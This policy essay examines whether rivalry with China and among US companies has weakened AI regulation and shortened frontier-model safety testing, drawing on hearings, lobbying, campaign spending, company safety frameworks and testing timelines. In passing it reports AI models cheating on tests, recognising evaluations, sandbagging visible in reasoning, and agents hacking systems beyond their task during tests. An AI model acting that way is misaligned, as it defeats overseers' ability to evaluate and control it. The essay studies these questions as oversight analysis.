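On 13 March 2025, OpenAI and Google both sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and cited China in support of almost every request. It argued that state AI laws would help China because they are easier to enforce against American companies. It counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had proposed that year, though by the end of 2026 only three states had frontier safety laws. On copyright, OpenAI wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on everything and American ones could not, but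 paying for copyrighted works would also cost OpenAI money regardless of what China did.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) refers to a "global AI competition" but names China only in a passage about patents. Google still asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models and wanted to train on publicly available copyrighted material. The companies' positions on these points evidently don't depend on the China argument.

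| Subject | OpenAI | Google | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws on frontier models | Override them for companies that join a voluntary federal scheme | Override them | Congress had not done so by December 2026 |
| Federal testing | Voluntary, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute | Voluntary, with the Commerce Department in the lead | Turned the institute into CAISI, with voluntary testing |
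| Biden's "AI diffusion" rule on chips and model weights | Keep its three tiers of countries but drop the limits on computing power | Criticised it as a burden on American cloud companies | Announced its end in May 2025 |

CAISI's new job closely resembled OpenAI's proposal, including checking foreign models for back doors and malign influence. Lobbying could explain the resemblance, or the administration may have already wanted the same thing. OpenAI also wanted to keep strict controls on advanced chips for China, but the administration later let Nvidia sell the H200 there.

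Both sides of the dispute over the diffusion rule also invoked China. OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's tiers to protect the American lead, while Cruz said the rule would hand key markets to China. Officials therefore couldn't use fear of China to determine which side was right.

### Altman in 2023 and 2025

Sam Altman's testimony to the Senate changed a great deal in two years. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) records that in May 2023 he called government intervention "critical" and suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a certain level of ability. His opening statement didn't mention China, though he said American leadership was critical if AI was to reflect democratic values.

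At the 2025 hearing, Cruz asked how harmful it would be to the race if the United States copied Europe with "a heavy-handed prior approval" process. Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, needed to set AI standards. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025) shows that the other three witnesses said yes, while Altman thought it could be helpful but wasn't needed.

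The change was smaller than these answers suggest. Cruz had asked about a heavy-handed system, and Altman told another senator that self-regulation wasn't enough. He explained that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far. But licensing is a form of prior approval, so his position had still changed a lot. Altman (2025) also expected AGI before Trump left office, according to *Testimony of Sam Altman*, so by his own forecast the danger was closer than before.

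China may be part of the explanation. OpenAI's submission cited DeepSeek's R1, released that January, as evidence that the American lead was narrowing. But Trump had also taken office and made clear that he wanted fewer rules, and OpenAI had more than 500 million weekly users and a much bigger business to protect. Altman had also objected to specific rules before. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a Reuters story, published nine days after the 2023 hearing, which reported that OpenAI might leave the European Union if regulations there were too tight.

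In September 2026 Altman changed his position again and agreed with Amodei's call to slow down. The growing power of the models explains this better than a change in the race with China, because the American lead was about as long then as it had been at the end of 2025.

It is also hard to judge from the two hearings how much Congress itself has changed. A Democrat chaired the 2023 hearing, held by a subcommittee on privacy, and compared AI with social media. Cruz chaired the 2025 hearing and chose its theme. Any difference in how often the two hearings mentioned China would partly reflect who chaired them.

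### What officials did with the argument

Some of the best evidence that officials believe the race story comes from the Biden administration. Amadori and colleagues quote journalists who spoke on background with Biden's senior officials. Whatever these officials said publicly about misinformation or lost jobs, in private they kept returning to the need to stop China from winning. Officials also use background conversations to influence the news, but they had less reason to exaggerate there than in public.

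The Biden administration restricted chip sales to China, which cost Nvidia a great deal of business. It would have had little reason to do this without the rivalry, so the framing did change a decision in this case. The same administration also required frontier developers to report their safety tests. Trump's officials shared the fear of China but repealed that requirement, so the fear can't explain why the two administrations differed. It may help explain why neither made a general rule that developers must get approval before releasing a model.

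The H200 sales weaken the case that the race drives Trump's policy. Rendall and colleagues take such sales as a sign that the US government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. Officials could still be sincere about the race if they expect the sales to keep China dependent on American chips. Even so, it is odd to treat a voluntary 90-day testing scheme as a threat to the US lead while selling China some of the computing power it lacks most.

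Trump's decision to call off the order containing that scheme is the hardest case to judge, and probably the one where the framing had the best chance of changing a safety policy. Trump cited the American lead, but David Sacks, who had lobbied against the order, was worried about licensing, which he could have feared without any Chinese competition. Trump may have believed his own explanation. The later cut to 30 days is consistent with that, but also with an ordinary compromise between advisers who disagreed. Outsiders can't tell which it was without a record of what the lobbyists told Trump.

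### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest campaign organisation, has used the China argument since it launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates. Fortune (2025) quoted its promise to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It wants light regulation and federal pre-emption of state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among the largest donors.

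The network also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which runs advertisements for federal instead of state regulation. It doesn't have to disclose its donors, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) notes.

The leaders of the network described in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) presented light regulation as crucial to the race against China. But KION described one of the network's ads, for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, that mentioned investing in American technology to beat China and never mentioned AI directly. The network presumably thought China would appeal to Republican primary voters more than AI would.

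Anthropic has given significant backing to Public First, a rival network that campaigns for stronger safeguards. Anthropic warns about China at least as forcefully as OpenAI does, so companies that share this concern about China have funded opposing campaigns on safety rules.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). They put $21.3 million of it into the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the spending may have defeated Bores without setting back AI safety policy.

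Before the general election, Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become, especially because of data centres and the threat to jobs. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that same night, and warnings about China do little to address people's worries about a data centre near their homes.

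These defeats don't prove that voters rejected light regulation, because it was a good year for Democrats and most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but it may be too early to tell. Paul Jorgensen, who researches campaign finance, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the spending would certainly affect how members of Congress vote. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that cryptocurrency committees have similar power, and that much of it comes from lawmakers' fear of them. A committee that lawmakers fear can influence their votes without winning elections, though losing the most visible races reduces that fear.

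### What the public wants

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) asked people in seven countries how much they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that AI requires regulation. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, so the public in both of the supposedly racing countries is relatively keen on regulation. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive, while political ideology made no difference.

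But it is easy to agree that AI "requires regulation" when the question doesn't mention that safety might mean slower progress or a smaller lead over China. A respondent could give the top score and still oppose a month of testing if told that China would use the month to catch up.

An experiment could settle this fairly cheaply. Researchers would randomly choose half of a sample to read that China is close behind, then ask everyone whether companies should have to wait for a safety test. A difference between the two groups would show how the framing affects opinion. No such experiment appears to be public, though one may exist. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* includes an experiment, but it compares the features of possible rules, not the reasons for having them. Testing congressional staff would be even more useful than testing voters, because staff help write the laws.

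### Explanations that don't need China

Dislike of regulation explains much of the push to deregulate AI. At the 2025 hearing, Cruz based much of his case on the internet of the 1990s, when Congress chose light rules and American technology companies grew far larger than European ones. He praised what he called a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes, passed in 1998, though it originally ran for three years and Congress later extended it. Two weeks after the hearing, the House passed its ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The precedent as Cruz described it could explain the ban's length better than the race argument does. Cruz also used competition with China to argue for light regulation, but he would probably have favoured it anyway.

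Company money matters too, but campaign spending can't explain the early decisions, because Trump repealed Biden's order and the Senate rejected the ten-year ban before Leading the Future existed. Ordinary lobbying, such as the March 2025 submissions, could have had an effect by then. Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the case for sacrificing regulation persists because it serves companies that want freedom and politicians who want a simple story. That is plausible, but the fact that they benefit from the argument doesn't show that they are the reason it succeeds.

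The framing's failures in Congress suggest that it is not very powerful. In 2025 Republicans controlled both chambers and the president was calling for pre-emption of state laws to keep ahead of China. Yet NOTUS reports that the attempt to limit those laws failed twice that year because of opposition from both parties, including in the 99 to 1 Senate vote. The argument has had more success with the president, who can sign or cancel an order without a majority. This would make sense if the framing mostly helps people who already want to act.

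Congress is also slow to regulate technology for reasons unrelated to competition with China. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Durbin said that the abuse of children on social media had gone almost two decades without attention, and that the Senate was designed to slow things down. Cantwell complained in 2025 that seven bills from her committee had stalled the year before. AI rules are harder to write than most because legislators must define a dangerous model and decide who should test it while the models keep changing. Even if China had no AI companies, Congress might well have passed no frontier safety law by the end of 2026.

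## Whether competition has shortened safety testing

Competition can weaken safety testing without changing any law, because AI companies mostly decide how long to test. OpenAI's testers have very probably had less time since 2024 than they had with GPT-4, released in 2023. Competition is the most likely reason, but the competitors in accounts of the change are mostly other American companies. China plays a smaller and mostly indirect part, by giving politicians a reason not to require a minimum testing time.

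"Less testing" can mean four different things:

- The testing window gets shorter.
- The tests get shallower, for example when an automated quiz replaces weeks of work by biologists.
- Outsiders get worse access, such as an early version of the model, a cap on how much they can use it, or no view of its reasoning.
- The public learns less about the results, or learns it later.

A company can get worse on one of these while it improves on another. Nearly all the detailed evidence concerns OpenAI, whose staff have talked to reporters and whose testers have published dates. Other companies may have cut their tests by more or by less than OpenAI.

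### From six months to eight days

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which retells a Financial Times report of April 2025.

The first well-documented case of shortened testing came in May 2024 with GPT-4o. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. Testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees, the Sun Journal reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and quotes an anonymous source as saying, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the preparedness team conceded that this was "just not the best way to do it", according to the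 Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*.

In OpenAI's defence, the employees expected GPT-4o to pass. OpenAI also said more than 70 outside experts helped assess the model's risks. This and the account of a single week of testing can both be true, because that week was for the new tests of catastrophic risk, while the experts had also worked on earlier versions.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its models from months to days, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Citing eight people familiar with the matter, it said the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. Some testers had less than a week. One tester told the paper, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." OpenAI replied that it still put safety first and that it used automated tools and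 tested nearly final versions of its models.

Five days after that report, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software for letting the model use tools. It expected that more testing effort would get better performance from the model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI concluded that neither model reached the level at which its stricter safeguards apply. A short test can prove that a model can do something dangerous, but it is weak evidence that the model can't. Short testing periods are therefore most harmful when a company justifies a release by arguing that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous.

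Testers and companies have themselves stated some of the later testing windows, which miclchen collects in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The table adds these to the earlier reports.

| Model | Release | Whose testing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Testers in general | Six months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's tests of catastrophic risk | One week |
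| Models tested around early 2025 | Various | OpenAI staff and outside groups | Days, sometimes less than a week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | Eight days |

These figures cover different testers and different kinds of test, so they don't form a single trend. The two METR rows are the most comparable, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a smaller step than GPT-5. The GPT-5 row shows that OpenAI gave at least one outside group several weeks to test months after the Financial Times story. The fall from six months is too large for these differences to explain easily, but it is much less clear how far testing windows have shrunk since 2024.

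The time between testing and release also limits how a developer can respond to the results. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. Six days is long enough to call off a launch or add a filter, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again.

The same problem came up with GPT-5.5. OpenAI changed the model's safeguards to fix a weakness and reported that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, couldn't properly check the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A company can give testers reasonable time and still release a version they never tested.

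In July 2026 some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The article doesn't name these testers or give dates for particular models. Their account is consistent with the eight-day testing window for GPT-5.5, but one article and one figure can't show how common such short windows are.

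### Quick tests and slow ones

OpenAI has a reasonable explanation for at least part of the change. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built a growing set of automated evaluations to keep up. Every model the framework covers goes through these evaluations. OpenAI does slower testing, such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts, when its Safety Advisory Group asks for it.

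Automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. A short test may also be enough for a model that differs little from one already tested. A company that releases one model a year might test it for 26 weeks. If it instead released eight models a year and tested each for two weeks, it would spend 16 weeks on testing, but each model would be a smaller step from the last. A fair comparison would divide testing time by the size of the step, which companies don't report.

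Companies can answer fewer and fewer of the important questions with quick tests. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use them to argue that the risk is low. The tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high, either. Anthropic therefore supported a trial in a real laboratory, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. A fast release schedule displaces the slow tests first, and these are the ones that could show whether a model would really help someone make a weapon.

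Companies can choose to test less often but more thoroughly. In October 2024, Anthropic moved its full assessments from every three months to every six, with an earlier assessment if a model's effective computing power grew fourfold. Under the three-month schedule, its teams had to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. Counting tests would make this change look like a cut, although the aim was to improve them.

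Some of the difficulty of safety testing has little to do with competition. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, found that in 16% of samples GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, Forkast reported. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may notice them without saying so.

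Good tests have also become expensive. EquiStamp, a testing company, was asked to build a harder hacking test from unpublished software flaws. A single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, which more weeks of access wouldn't cover, and other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

### What outsiders can use and publish

OpenAI describes its side of the arrangement in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Outsiders help in three ways:

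- Some run their own tests on early versions of a model. For GPT-5 these covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking.
- Some review OpenAI's methods. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible, and outside reviewers recommended changes to the procedure. OpenAI published which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others.
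- Experts try out tasks from their own field. Biologists judged how much a version of GPT-5 without refusals would help a beginner compared with someone like themselves.

Outside testers' access to AI models appears to have improved in some ways. Several groups could read GPT-5's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which can reveal that it is underperforming on purpose. METR could also read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, and it had the final version of the model, a version without guardrails, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). A tester with this much access can evidently see more than any outside tester could in 2023. Other testers told Axios that they often share one connection to a model and soon reach its usage limit. They therefore can't run a large test before the model is released.

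OpenAI also controls what testers publish. Under the contract excerpts it released, findings from an unreleased model are OpenAI's confidential information, and testers need written approval to publish them. OpenAI describes this as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but METR disclosed that its GPT-5.6 Sol report needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

OpenAI offers to pay its testers regardless of the result, but it doesn't have to invite them back. Chan told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side", and he attributed the short testing windows and limited access to this dependence. If he is right, a tester who needs three weeks and gets one has little power to object.

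METR has tried a form of review that doesn't depend on a launch date. According to a progress report by METR (2026), its Frontier Risk Report of early 2026 combined information from companies about how they use AI agents internally with six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own systems.

Companies have also released models before publishing their safety reports. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks, that August. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

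Publication is the only measure for which American law now sets a minimum, through California's SB 53. Safety reports were getting longer before that law took effect. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 43 pages long in February 2025, and the one for Claude 4, three months later, was about 120 pages. Longer reports give outsiders more to check, though they don't prove that the tests were better.

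### Models that companies held back

Companies have sometimes delayed or restricted a model during intense competition, as with the limited releases of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 2026. METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, and the model went live on 9 July, according to Forkast. The public therefore had an outside assessment 13 days before the general release.

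In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a pause in internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet new security requirements. OpenAI also monitored the model for risky actions and planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations.

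OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after that announcement. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development at the Critical level until the company has specified suitable safeguards. The company had not concluded that Astra was at that level, and it halted only some activities. The episode shows that an alarming result can interrupt work at a leading company, but that the interruption can be short, even for the most worrying result OpenAI had announced under its framework.

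Testing before release can also come too late, because a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, made this point after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a safety test in July 2026, and he wants outside testing to start earlier. Earlier testing would also reduce the conflict with launch dates, because testers wouldn't have to fit all their work into the last few weeks.

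### Which rival sets the pace

People who describe the competitive pressure mostly name American companies. City AM's account of the Financial Times story lists Google, Meta and xAI as the competitors. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, described a race between Anthropic and OpenAI.

The dates also make fear of a Chinese competitor an unlikely reason for squeezing GPT-4o's tests into a week. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference and eight months before China's DeepSeek released R1, the model that alarmed Washington. OpenAI had no close rival in any country while it was testing GPT-4, which may be why it tested that model for six months. This fits the race models, in which a leader takes more care when the runner-up is further behind.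 But GPT-4's abilities were also much harder to predict than those of most later releases, which is a good reason to test for longer.

There is one good piece of evidence for a direct Chinese effect. A week after R1 came out in January 2025, Sam Altman praised it and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". By his account, Chinese competition changed OpenAI's release dates. Testers may have lost time as a result. The Financial Times story appeared less than three months later, but nobody has shown that what it reported is connected to Altman's announcement.

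Fear of China could also shorten safety testing indirectly, by preventing a law that would set a minimum testing window for every American developer. Without such a law, developers competing with each other in the US would remain free to shorten their tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in the City AM article that no law made companies reveal what their models could do and that "they're all in a rush".

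There had never been any such minimum for deregulation in the name of competition to remove, and OpenAI squeezed the GPT-4o tests while Biden's order was still in force. Any indirect effect of competition on testing therefore depends on whether it kept the United States from adopting new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued against such rules in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The companies' own opposition to some rules has also been an obstacle. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states.

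The cut in the federal voluntary programme's testing window from 90 days to 30 may be the clearest case of the China argument shortening testing, if Trump's explanation was sincere. Thirty days is still longer than any window the table lists for an outside group. If the government made the 30-day programme compulsory and let private testers use the same window, they would have more time than they have reported getting since 2025.

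Anthropic describes a similar indirect effect on its own policy. When it loosened its safety commitments in February 2026, one reason it gave was an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which policymakers put competitiveness and growth first. Its post about the change didn't mention China. The post is evidence that national politics can affect what a company promises, though Anthropic also had a commercial interest in loosening its own promises.

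### The records that would settle it

Companies already have most of the information needed to measure these effects. For each major release, they could publish:

- the launch date they first planned, and when they chose it
- when each group of testers received the model, and how far it was from the final version
- how many hours and how much computing power the testers used
- what the testers found and what the company changed as a result
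- the actual release date and the reason for any change

If rivalry among American companies is the main cause, testing windows should shrink when another American company is about to launch a model. If rivalry with China matters much, they should also shrink after Chinese releases such as R1 and Kimi K3. If neither happens, the shorter windows may come mostly from automation and more frequent updates.

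Each company makes only a few major releases a year, so it could take years to tell from statistics alone whether competition has shortened safety testing. Internal messages about why a launch date moved would be more useful. A licensed verifier under the proposed FRONTIER Act could read them, but so far the public has depended on leaks.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Competition also affects safety through competitor clauses in companies' safety policies, which let a company loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without similar safeguards. The usual justification is marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unguarded model, strict safeguards on a second model prevent less harm.

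OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit clause on lowering safety requirements in response to a rival. It applies when another developer builds or releases a model that lacks comparable safeguards and has High or Critical capability in hacking, biological and chemical weapons, or AI self-improvement. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this. It may then lower its requirements in that area if it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

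These conditions would prevent a quiet or careless use of the clause, but the last one is weak. If the rival has almost no safeguards, a company can be stricter and still have very few. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group also considers other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce this. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a rival without using the clause.

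Google DeepMind relies on this kind of ordinary judgment. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models when it decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. If other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. It can also treat its protection against theft as adequate if it matches that of similar models elsewhere. If every company used that test, none would have to improve. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the policy, describes the latest version as an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

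Anthropic's approach has changed the most. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model needed stronger security than the company could provide. Under the competitor clause, which appeared in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to admit the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

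In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

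1. Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

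Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless or secretive competitor, the situation race models treat as especially dangerous. One such company, American or Chinese, is enough to cancel the second promise. Anthropic still says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. It argues that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument is serious, but any company that trusts itself more than its rivals can make it.

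thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought the change broke the company's commitments. GovAI's reaction was also rather negative at first, but its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguards. The company also took on new duties, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months. If it relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, must both approve.

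| Company | When rivals count | What can loosen | Check on its use | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Required safeguards in that area | Public announcement, little added risk, stricter than the rival | No announcement appears to exist |
| Google DeepMind | In any decision about a model that could help with serious misuse | Safeguards against misuse, protection against theft | Internal judgment | Outsiders can't tell |
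| Anthropic | Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic wants to go ahead | The level of risk it accepts | Published reasoning, approval by board and trust | In July 2026 it wrote that the situation it feared hadn't yet arisen |

Competition may have affected these policies despite the lack of announced uses. Anthropic didn't need its old footnote, because it rewrote the whole policy. Using the footnote would have required Anthropic to point to a competitor that had crossed a threshold or was about to, while rewriting the policy required only the approval of its board, in consultation with the trust.

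Chinese models could become a common trigger for these clauses. If they stay four to seven months behind American models in hacking, anyone will be able to download a weakly guarded equivalent of each dangerous American model within about half a year. American companies could then argue that their own safeguards at that level no longer achieve much. That would be true for the older model, but OpenAI's High level covers a wide range, and a Chinese model that has just reached it wouldn't make it safe to remove the safeguards from a much stronger American one.

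Laws can limit how far companies rely on such clauses. OpenAI has a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under Californian and European law. Under that policy, OpenAI won't release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and the rules for accepting risk make no exception for a rival's behaviour. OpenAI still has much freedom to decide what is acceptable.

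## Timelines set by safety conditions

Under a competitor clause, the least careful company can end up setting everyone's schedule. In a safety-led timeline, development or release goes ahead when a model meets stated safety conditions, not on a date or because a rival has moved. It needs four parts:

- a measured trigger, such as a score on a hacking test, that brings the rule into force
- a safeguard that the company must then have in place
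- someone who checks the safeguard and doesn't gain from a quick release
- a consequence if the check fails, such as a ban on release

Many AI policies lack one or two of these. The White House Accord of September 2026, for example, calls for outside checks but sets no penalty for failing one.

### From a test result to a late release

Suppose a law covers any model that can turn at least 10 of 40 unpublished software flaws into working attacks. The law requires such a model to have a filter, a second program that screens requests and blocks help with hacking. The public can use the model only after an outside team has shown, with 95% confidence, that skilled attempts to get round the filter succeed less than 5% of the time.

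A company plans to release a model in three weeks, or 15 working days. The model turns 14 of the flaws into attacks, so the rule applies. The outside team needs to make 59 attempts without a success, because if the true success rate were 5%, the chance of 59 failures in a row would be just under 5% (0.95⁵⁹). Five testers who each finish one serious attempt a day need 12 working days to make them.

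If the filter blocks every attempt, the team finishes before the planned release and the rule causes no delay. Suppose instead that four of the first 40 attempts get through. The company withdraws the filter after eight days and spends ten days improving it, and then the team starts again. This time the filter blocks all 59 attempts, which take 12 days. The model comes out after 30 working days, three weeks late.

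The testing time here depends on the safety standard and the number of testers. If lawmakers wanted the success rate below 1%, the team would need 299 attempts, which would take five testers 60 working days. But 25 testers could finish in 12, so a government in a hurry could pay for more testers and keep the standard.

A conditional rule also partly addresses the White House's view that the companies' fears are overblown. Officials can adopt such a rule without agreeing on how likely a disaster is, because a model that never reaches the trigger can be released on schedule. But the best models are already good enough at hacking to set off any sensible trigger for that risk, so sceptics would have to accept some delay now. They would not have to accept delay over loss of control until a test found signs of it.

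### A vaccine and an election

In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set a safety condition that conflicted with a political deadline. Trump had repeatedly suggested that a Covid vaccine could be ready before the presidential election on 3 November. On 6 October the FDA published its conditions for emergency authorisation, including that researchers had to have followed at least half the trial participants for at least two months after their last dose. Side effects that vaccines plausibly cause usually start within about six weeks, so two months of follow-up would catch most of them.

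The White House had held up the guidance, and Trump called it a "political hit job". Pfizer's large trial had started on 27 July and gave people two doses three weeks apart, so it couldn't reach the two-month median follow-up before the election. Pfizer announced on 9 November that the vaccine worked, applied for authorisation on 20 November once it had the follow-up data, and received it on 11 December.

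The company therefore applied 11 days after its first good result, at a time when Covid was killing more than 1,000 Americans a day. Supplies were small at first, so an earlier start would have protected few people immediately, but waiting still did harm. The FDA kept its condition even though Russia, a foreign rival, had approved its own vaccine in August, before any large trial, and named it Sputnik V.

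Vaccine makers saved far more time by running steps in parallel. They overlapped trial phases, started mass production before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and sent regulators data as it came in. Governments took on much of the financial risk by ordering doses in advance. The FDA also compromised by accepting a shorter follow-up than the six months or so it normally wanted for full approval.

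AI companies could copy much of this. They could let outsiders test unfinished versions during training and build filters before they know whether a model will need them. But the FDA had the legal power to refuse, and it could base its two months on decades of experience with other vaccines. Nobody has comparable experience with how long a dangerous tendency in an AI model takes to show. Unlike a vaccine, an AI model can also notice that it is being tested and behave better.

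### What changed after the 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, including Elon Musk, wanted companies and outside experts to use that time to write shared safety rules, but no major company paused.

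Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models deceive, cheat and break into systems, so researchers can study these problems directly.

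That is a good reason to think slowing down is more useful now, but a less convincing reason to have done nothing in 2023. Companies could have used six months to agree on tests, improve their security and set up outside evaluation. They were still working on all three in late 2026.

Amodei's requests grew quickly during 2026. In a June essay, he called transparency laws, chip controls and data on jobs "not enough", though they had seemed like all that was possible, and cited Mythos Preview as proof that AI now affected national security. He wanted governments to be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July, 1,134 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a statement calling for a coordinated slowdown. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin,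 2026) mentions this statement among several earlier calls. By September, Amodei wanted to slow the growth of capabilities itself.

He gave two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task.

### Three steps in September

*We Must Pace the Frontier* sets out three steps, which Amodei says needn't happen strictly in order.

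1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, outside testers with continuing, employee-like access. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help judge whether models are aligned. They look at how a company trains its models as well as at the finished product.
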